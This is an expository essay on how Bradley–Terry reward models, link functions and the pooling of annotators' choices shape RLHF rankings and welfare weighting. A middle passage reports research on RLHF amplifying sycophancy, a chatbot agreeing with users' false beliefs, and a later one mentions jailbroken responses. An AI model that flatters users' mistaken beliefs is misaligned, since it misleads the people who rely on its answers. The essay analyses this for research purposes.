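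The model in *Isotonic Bradley-Terry Model for Paired Comparison Data* (Yamasaki, 2026) learns the link from the data together with the scores. The learned link can have flat stretches, where different scores predict the same win rate, so Yamasaki ranks competitors by Borda count instead of by score. A competitor's Borda count is the sum of its predicted win probabilities against every competitor, so it doesn't require choosing a single reference, but it does depend on who else is in the comparison. If one competitor beats weak opponents more reliably than another does, adding several weak opponents can change the order of the two.

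### When the links can't both fit

Both links fit Ana's and Ben's choices exactly because each policy has been compared only with the status quo. If Ana compares X with Y, the logistic link predicts that she will choose X 98.1% of the time, and the probit link predicts 92.6%. For Ben, the logistic link predicts that he will choose Y over X 94.1% of the time, and the probit link predicts 95.4%. If we already knew Ana's other win rates, about 140 of her choices between X and Y would usually be enough to distinguish the two links.

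If Ana chooses X over Y 95% of the time, neither link fits. The fitted scores are then a compromise, and the predicted probabilities differ from the observed ones. Formulas that use only p can now give different answers under different links.

A compromise of this kind can reverse a comparison of averages. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with a user's false belief. It compares the average scores of responses that agree with the user and responses that correct the user. When the divergence penalty is strong enough that training changes the model only slightly, training on a prompt makes agreement more common if the agreeing responses have the higher average.

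To measure the preferences behind these scores, they take every pair of one agreeing and one correcting response, convert the agreeing response's win rate into a score difference with F⁻¹, and average the differences. We can call this average the tilt towards agreement. It depends on the link even when the model fits. Suppose the agreeing response wins 80% of the time in 70% of the pairs, and only 3% of the time in the other 30%. The tilt is −0.07 in logits and +0.02 in probits, so agreeing responses score lower on average than correcting ones under the logit link but higher under the probit link.

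If the link is correct, the tilt equals the difference between the two average scores. Shapira and colleagues show that this equality can fail badly when the link is wrong. In their example, responses a and b agree with the user, and c and d correct the user. The starting model produces a, b, c and d with probabilities of 10%, 50%, 30% and 10%, which also determine how often annotators see each pair. The table shows how often annotators choose the first response in each pair and what the best Bradley–Terry fit predicts.

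| Pair | Actual win rate | Bradley–Terry prediction |
|---|---|---|
| a over b | 49.1% | 43% |
| a over c | 41.4% | 40% |
| a over d | 12.6% | 50% |
| b over c | 35.6% | 47% |
| b over d | 98.0% | 58% |
| c over d | 5.6% | 61% |

In Shapira and colleagues' fit, agreeing responses score 0.066 lower on average than correcting ones, even though the tilt in logits is +0.316, which suggests that agreeing responses should score higher. A shortage of data can't explain this, because the fit uses the exact win rates.

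The fit fails because the choices contain a cycle in which b usually beats d, d usually beats c, and c usually beats b. The 98% win rate of b over d has a logit of 3.89, which adds 0.81 to the tilt after weighting. But the model can't reproduce that win rate without fitting the other pairs in the cycle less well. Annotators see b and c together more often than any other pair, and c usually wins, so the fit gives c the higher score.

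It is less clear that the fitted scores are the ones in error. If we average the actual win rates instead of their logits, agreeing responses win 48.4% of mixed pairs. The fitted scores and the average win rate both rank the correcting responses higher, while the average logit ranks the agreeing ones higher because of one extreme win rate. We can safely conclude only that when the model doesn't fit, these averages measure different things and can have different signs.

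Shapira and colleagues also give a bound on how far the average scores can stray. Let ε be the average error in the predicted win rates of mixed pairs, and suppose that all the actual and predicted rates lie between δ and 1 − δ. Then

difference in average scores ≥ tilt − ε / [δ(1 − δ)]

If the rates stay between 10% and 90% and the average error is one percentage point, a tilt above 0.11 guarantees that agreeing responses score higher on average. If the rates can reach 99.9%, the same guarantee requires a tilt above 10 for the same average error. In the example with four responses, ε is about 0.17 and δ is 0.02, so the bound allows an error of almost 9 logits and guarantees nothing. Averages of logits are most sensitive to such errors when they include win rates like Ana's for X.

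### A sensitivity check

A developer who wants to rank policies by transformed scores would first refit the model under several links, because converting the logistic scores into probits is enough only when every link fits the choices exactly. With direct preference optimisation, this means replacing the usual loss with Kruzhilov's general form, −log F(βΔ). At the start of training, the slope of this loss is 0.5β under the logistic link and 0.8β under the probit link, so keeping the same β would make the early updates 1.6 times as large under the probit link. The developer might then mistake the effect of faster training for an effect of the noise assumption.

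A learned link is a useful addition to the list. In Kallus's simulations, the true link was the average of two logistic curves shifted in opposite directions. Direct preference optimisation did as well as the alternatives when the shift was zero, but earned less reward as the shift grew. A method that estimated the link during training did best throughout. A small experiment with a 600-million-parameter Qwen3 model, repeated only four times, gave similar results for direct preference optimisation, although estimating the link made training less stable. These experiments measured average reward, not how different people fared, but they show that the wrong link can affect the trained model as well as the reported scores.

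Trying several links will not reveal every failure. In the four-response example, the Bradley–Terry predictions all lie between 39% and 61%, where the logistic and probit links nearly agree, so a probit fit would also give the agreeing responses a lower average score. The developer should therefore also compare predicted win rates with observed ones. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives an exact test for the Bradley–Terry model: the observed log-odds must add up to zero around every cycle of comparisons. They add up to 7.3 around the cycle from b to d to c and back to b. Each response in this cycle beats the next more than half the time, so the corresponding sum would be positive under any increasing link. The same paper finds cyclic patterns in Chatbot Arena votes that are too large to be sampling noise.

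The second step is to put the scores into matching units, since the same κ gives more priority when the scores are larger. The developer picks a win rate, such as 75%, and rescales each set of scores so that this win rate corresponds to the same score difference. At 75%, this means multiplying the probit scores by 1.63.

The developer then recomputes the ranking for a range of κ, starting from the plain sum at κ = 0, and reports where the order changes. The results for Ana and Ben follow, with all scores in units that match the logits at 75%.

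| Link | Sum for X | Sum for Y | Y ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probit | 3.66 | 4.05 | at every κ |
| Race to two points | 4.65 | 4.19 | above κ = 0.035 |
| Logistic | 5.52 | 4.33 | above κ = 0.073 |
| Laplace | 8.40 | 5.10 | above κ = 0.115 |
| Cauchy | 348 | 8.45 | above κ = 0.132 |

Y ranks higher under all five links when κ is above 0.132. At κ = 0.132, a person one point below another gets 14% more weight. Anyone who wants at least that much priority can choose Y without knowing the noise distribution, but someone who wants less needs evidence about the link.

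In the Cauchy row, X leads the plain sum by about 340 points, almost all of them Ana's, yet a modest κ reverses the ranking. The exponential form limits how much one person's gains can add, because −exp(−κr) never rises above zero however large r becomes.

The report should also state the win rate used for matching. If the developer matches the scores at 90% instead of 75%, the Laplace ranking changes at κ = 0.133 rather than 0.115, even though the choices and the fitted model are the same.

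## What do the scores measure when people disagree or differ in consistency?

Most reward models pool the choices of many annotators, so a score difference of 2.2 between responses a and b can come from noise in each person's choices or from a fixed 90–10 split between people. If it comes from a split, it reflects the size of the majority, not how strongly anyone prefers either response. The difference would still be 2.2 if the majority barely cared which response it got and the minority cared a great deal.

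Asking each annotator about the same pair twice would separate noise from disagreement. If everyone picks *a* 90% of the time, a person's two answers match 82% of the time, whereas they always match if everyone has a fixed preference. Reward-model data contain few such repeats.

### Pooling two people's choices

Suppose two people each follow the Bradley–Terry model. One scores a 4 points above b and chooses it 98% of the time. The other scores a 1 point below b and chooses it 27% of the time. If they make equally many comparisons, a wins 62.5% of them, and the pooled score difference is

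log(0.625 / 0.375) = 0.51

The mean of their own score differences is 1.5, about three times as large. Other groups with quite different preferences produce the same pooled score:

| Individual score differences | Mean | Lowest | Pooled score difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and −1 | 1.5 | −1 | 0.51 |
| 0.51 and 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2.7, 2.7 and −6 | −0.2 | −6 | 0.51 |

In the last group, the mean favours b but the pooled score favours a. Halpern and colleagues point out that we could reliably infer the mean from pooled win rates only if the link function were linear.

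Pooling comparisons from different people averages σ(d) over them, where d is each person's own score difference. The function σ, which Fu and colleagues used as a bounded reward, is S-shaped, concave when d is positive and convex when d is negative. A small change in one person's d changes the average in proportion to σ(d)(1 − σ(d)), which is 0.25 if the person is indifferent and 0.018 if d is 4 or −4. Small changes in d therefore affect the average least for people with strong preferences in either direction.

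For people who lose from a response, pooling does the opposite of giving priority to the worse off. A response that leaves one person level with b and another 4 points below it gets a higher pooled score than one that leaves both 2 points below.

Applying a concave function to the pooled score can't correct this. All three groups in the table have a pooled score of 0.51, so any function of that score gives them the same value. The transform can still shift training towards prompts with low pooled scores, but it can't take into account which people are badly served.

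### Borda counts

With more than two responses, the fitted scores also depend on which other responses annotators see. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, study "hidden context", which is anything that affects a person's choice but isn't in the reward model's input. Examples are the annotator's identity, the day of the week, and whether the instructions asked for helpful or harmless answers.

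In the paper's main example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose, for illustration, that mentioning the grant lowers the score by 1 point for the 80% of students with high incomes and raises it by 6 for the rest. The mean change is +0.4, but the pooled score falls by 0.34.

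Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry model fitted to such data ranks responses by Borda count, the average share of comparisons that a response wins against the others. They assume unlimited data, equally frequent pairs and a separate free score for each response. Halpern and colleagues give a short proof. At the best fit, raising or lowering any one score must not improve the loss, and this requires

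average of σ(r(y) − r(z)) over the other responses z = average actual win rate of y

The left side rises with r(y), so a response with a higher average win rate must have a higher score. Zermelo stated this identity for choices that fit the model exactly. Responses that appear in more comparisons count for more in the average.

Suppose three annotators rank the responses a, b, c from best to worst, and two rank them b, c, a. Then a beats both b and c by three votes to two, which makes it the Condorcet winner, the response that beats every other in a head-to-head vote. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* warns that Borda count, which ranks responses by average win rate, can miss such winners. Here it puts b first, with an average win rate of 70%, compared with 60% for a and 20% for c. Bradley–Terry also puts b first, with scores of about 1.55 for b, 1.24 for a and 0 for c. If c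 were absent, a would score about 0.41 above b.

Since everyone prefers b to c, c could be a copy of b with a spelling error. Adding this slightly worse copy is enough to put b ahead of a. Halpern and colleagues think this problem arises especially naturally with language models, which produce many paraphrases of the same answer. They describe a remedy that gives less weight to responses that have many similar ones, but the developer then has to decide when two responses count as similar.

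Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their preferences. If the three annotators who like a best pretend to prefer c to b, b's average win rate drops to 40% and a comes first.

Borda count tends to favour compromises over responses that divide people. In the example, nobody ranks b last. The count depends on how many responses a person ranks below b, not on how bad any of them would be for that person, so this tendency is not concern for the worse off.

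Some developers replace the votes on each pair with the majority's choice before fitting the model, which removes the remaining evidence of how large each majority was. According to Halpern and colleagues, the model then ranks responses by how many pairwise majority votes they win, which puts response a first in the example.

Real reward models can't set every score freely, and this can cause worse failures. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that a reward model whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features can rank one response above another that every annotator prefers.

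### Recovering separate groups

A developer could instead try to work out from pooled choices which groups the annotators belong to. Suppose there are two groups, a share q of the annotators belongs to the first, and each group has its own strengths, u and v. The pooled win rate of i over j is

p(i, j) = q u(i) / (u(i) + u(j)) + (1 − q) v(i) / (v(i) + v(j))

With n responses, there are n(n − 1)/2 win rates, each giving one equation, and 2n − 1 unknowns, because each group's strengths have an arbitrary unit. Four responses give six equations for seven unknowns, and five give ten equations for nine unknowns.

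Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) prove in *On the Identifiability of Mixtures of Ranking Models* that knowing every win rate among five responses exactly is almost always enough to identify the two groups, apart from swapping their labels. The exceptions are special combinations of strengths that have zero probability under any smooth distribution.

One of these exceptions matters for fairness. Suppose the groups are equally large and have exactly opposite preferences, so that v(i) = 1 / u(i). Every pooled win rate is then 50%, whether the groups have strong preferences or none. Exact symmetry is unlikely, but with limited data a nearly even split would look much the same.

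Halpern and colleagues report, more generally, that if each annotator makes only one comparison, we can't tell an indifferent population from one evenly split between strong opposing preferences. An egalitarian would treat these populations differently. This doesn't contradict Zhang and colleagues, who assume exactly two groups and exclude the exceptions.

Collecting more comparisons per person helps distinguish disagreement from indifference. If half the population scores a 4 points above b and half scores it 4 points below, a person asked twice gives the same answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for an indifferent person. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that two comparisons per annotator can identify the distribution of preference types, under some conditions on how preferences relate to features of the responses. A developer could then apply a concave function to each type's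 scores, although each type would still have its own zero and its own noise unit.

Siththaranjan and colleagues instead estimate a distribution of scores for each response. They tested this on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, pooled without labels showing which was which. The distributions revealed where the two aims conflicted. Penalising responses with uncertain scores greatly reduced how often the reward model preferred jailbroken responses, in which a chatbot complies with a disguised harmful request. Risk aversion works here because it is applied to the distribution, which still shows the disagreement that a single score would hide. But if each annotator judges a pair only once, a wide distribution could also come from inconsistency in individual annotators' judgments.

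### The same preferences with different noise

Fitting a separate model to each person avoids pooling different people's judgments, but it gives more weight to people who judge more consistently. Suppose an answer gives Clara and Dan each 2 units more benefit than the reference response. Clara judges carefully and has a noise scale of 0.5, while Dan is often distracted and has a noise scale of 2. Each score is the extra benefit divided by the person's noise scale, so the answer scores 4 for Clara and 1 for Dan.

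Suppose policy P gives Clara answers worth 3 units and Dan answers worth 1, while policy Q gives Clara 2 and Dan 3. Q has the higher total value, 5 against 4, and its worse-off person gets 2 units rather than 1. But the fitted scores for Clara and Dan are 6 and 0.5 under P, and 4 and 1.5 under Q, so P has the higher sum, 6.5 against 5.5. In pooled data, by contrast, each person contributes at most one full vote per comparison, however consistent they are.

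A concave transform changes Clara's weight but does not correct it. The table shows how much a small gain in value for Clara counts relative to an equal gain for Dan under the exponential form, −Σ exp(−κr), with κ = 0.5. In each row, Clara and Dan are equally well off.

| Value to each person | Clara's score | Dan's score | Clara's weight relative to Dan's |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −4 | −1 | 17.9 |
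| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 1 | 0.9 |

Clara's scores are always further from zero than Dan's, so she appears better off than him above the reference and worse off below it. In the first and last rows, the transform gives one of them priority although neither is worse off.

### Attention and choice temperature

*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* traces differences in noise to differences in attention. In its model, the log-odds of choosing a over b are

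η + β (R(a) − R(b))

where R is how good a response would seem after careful thought, β measures attention, and η is a default tendency, such as a liking for the response shown first. If η is zero, β is the reciprocal of the noise scale, so Clara's β is 2 and Dan's is 0.5. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close in value from comparisons that are hard because the difference is hidden, as with a medical error that many annotators miss.

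If a person's attention is the same for every pair, it only rescales their scores. The model's normalisation makes the scores sum to zero, which fixes their zero point but not their unit. The unit still depends on β, so Clara's scores remain four times as large as Dan's. The Bradley–Terry model can also perfectly represent a consistent liking for a certain format, by adding a constant to the score of each response in that format. A good fit therefore doesn't show that the scores measure considered value.

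Inattention also makes preferences harder to detect. When attention is low, the number of comparisons needed to learn which response someone prefers grows in proportion to 1/β², so Dan would need about 16 times as many as Clara.

The effects of attention and disagreement are hard to separate in pooled data. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* finds that cyclic patterns in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes account for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where the Bradley–Terry model is true. Uneven attention could cause such cycles, but so could pooling votes from people who disagree with each other, even if each person is perfectly consistent.

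Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Coefficients*, remove differences in noise by fixing a different quantity. They start with several language models, each trained to do well on one property, such as accuracy or brevity, and average the models' parameters with weights that suit a particular user. To learn the weights w from the user's choices, they assume that the log-odds are

(w₁d₁ + … + w_Ld_L) / τ

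Here each d is the difference between two responses on one property, and τ is the choice temperature, which is higher for less consistent users. Doubling both τ and every weight would not change the predictions, so Shen and colleagues require the weights to sum to one.

Suppose two users both have weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and a pair of responses has differences of 1 and −0.5. The weighted sum is 0.55. A user with τ = 0.25 chooses the first response 90% of the time, and one with τ = 0.5 chooses it 75% of the time. The fitted weights are the same for both, so the more consistent user's priorities no longer count for more.

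This normalisation also discards information. Shen and colleagues divide the differences for each pair by the largest absolute difference in that pair, so 0.2 and −0.1 become 1 and −0.5, as do 2 and −1. The model then predicts the same choice probability for both pairs, although the differences in one are ten times as large. Giving everyone a total weight of one also hides whether some people care more than others about all the properties.

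The method can still personalise a chatbot, because that requires only one user's relative priorities. With 100 choices from each simulated user, the personalised models won 91.7% of decided comparisons against an equal-weight average on radiology summaries, 77.1% on image captions and 64.3% on stories. We can't infer from these results how to add up different users' scores.

### Just-noticeable differences as a common unit

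Some economists would defend giving Clara more weight. A just-noticeable difference is the smallest change a person detects with some fixed probability, usually 75%. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 75% win rate corresponds to a score difference of 1.1, so dividing a person's score difference by 1.1 gives its size in just-noticeable differences. Adding up separately fitted scores therefore gives everyone's just-noticeable differences equal weight.

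The economist Francis Edgeworth proposed this rule in 1881: "Just perceivable increments of pleasure, of all pleasures for all persons, are equateable." Argenziano and Gilboa (2018), in *Perception-Theoretic Foundations of Weighted Utilitarianism*, derive it from an assumption about social preferences. They start from Luce's observation that nobody can taste one extra grain of sugar in a cup of coffee, though enough grains make an obvious difference. Person i therefore prefers x to y only if u(x) − u(y) exceeds a threshold δᵢ, and society has its own threshold δ₀.

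Their main axiom, Consistency, covers changes that affect only one person's goods. Society prefers such a change exactly when that person does. If Dan gains slightly more than one just-noticeable difference, society must prefer the change, and if he gains slightly less, it must not. Each of Dan's steps must therefore raise social welfare by exactly δ₀, however well off he and everyone else are. The same holds for Clara, so for outcomes separated by whole steps, social welfare is

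W = c + (δ₀/δ₁)u₁ + … + (δ₀/δₙ)uₙ

Ng derives the same rule in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* from an axiom first published in 1975. Under this axiom, society should prefer x to y if nobody prefers y to x and at least half the population prefers x to y. With two people, a barely noticeable gain for Clara therefore outweighs a loss that Dan just fails to notice. The same is true with their roles reversed, so their just-noticeable differences must count equally.

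Argenziano and Gilboa object that this axiom allows society to take things from people as long as they don't notice. Ng replies that their own sum would allow the same transfer, and that neither axiom would allow taking a cent from everyone to make one person rich. Ng also points out that Consistency is convincing only if people care about nothing but their own goods. This condition is more likely to hold for a chatbot that answers each user privately than for one that writes a single statement for a whole group.

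### Discernment and well-being

Noticing differences sometimes indicates need. Argenziano and Gilboa's example is a disabled driver, who notices every extra hundred metres between a parking space and the door when other drivers might not. They also expect an extra dollar to produce fewer noticeable improvements for a rich person than for a poor one, which supports progressive taxation.

In their wine example, the rule gives the better of two bottles to an expert, who can distinguish many grades of quality between them, rather than to a beginner, who finds that they taste alike. Argenziano and Gilboa admit that this seems unfair, and suggest that it seems so because the beginner could learn. In a two-period version of their model, drinking good wine makes a person more sensitive to it later, so society may do better by giving some to the beginner first.

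This reply explains why the beginner should get some of the wine, but it doesn't show that noticing more differences means enjoying the wine more. A beginner might get great pleasure from any decent bottle. Similarly, an annotator who spots every misplaced comma in a chatbot's responses would have more just-noticeable differences than one who reads for the general sense, and would therefore get more weight.

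Noise also changes for reasons unrelated to well-being. If Clara judges responses late at night and her noise scale doubles, her scores halve, and so does her weight in the sum. To defend the rule by counting only the differences people would notice with full attention, we would need evidence beyond the comparisons, because *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* shows that choices alone don't determine how much attention people paid.

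Making weights depend on sensitivity can go wrong, as Edgeworth's use of it shows. He gave each being a pleasure function k(f(y) − f(b)), where y is the stimulus it receives, b is the lowest level that gives any pleasure, f is concave, and k is its capacity for pleasure. If f is the logarithm, total pleasure is highest when people receive resources in proportion to k. A person with four times another's capacity would get 80% of the resources the two share.

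Edgeworth believed that capacity for pleasure depended on a being's place in evolution and differed between classes, sexes and races. In *Edgeworth's exact and naturally weighted evolutionary utilitarianism*, Baccini (2025) writes that Edgeworth used this belief to justify privilege and to argue for concentrating education on the "most advanced" classes. Baccini considers this inequality to be part of the theory's structure. Someone could accept just-noticeable differences as a unit without sharing Edgeworth's prejudices, but any error in measuring sensitivity would still change how much each person counts.

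### Priority to the worse off

Developers could use just-noticeable differences to justify treating noise as a common unit, but the same arguments rule out a concave transform. Suppose we counted how many just-noticeable differences each person was above some starting point, and defined social welfare as the sum of the square roots of those counts. A person's first just-noticeable difference would then add far more to social welfare than their hundredth. No single social threshold could match both, so the sum would violate Consistency.

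Ng rejects strictly concave welfare functions for another reason. Utility already reflects that an extra dollar does less for the rich, so in Ng's view a concave function of utility discounts the same gains twice. This argument assumes that society should value equal gains in utility equally, which prioritarians dispute.

A prioritarian could also keep only one direction of the Consistency axiom. Society would still prefer any change that one person noticeably prefers when nobody else is affected, but it could also value improvements too small for a badly off person to notice. One just-noticeable difference might then count for twice the social threshold for the worst off, and fall towards the threshold for the best off. Argenziano and Gilboa acknowledge that this weaker axiom allows many other welfare functions, including some that are not sums.
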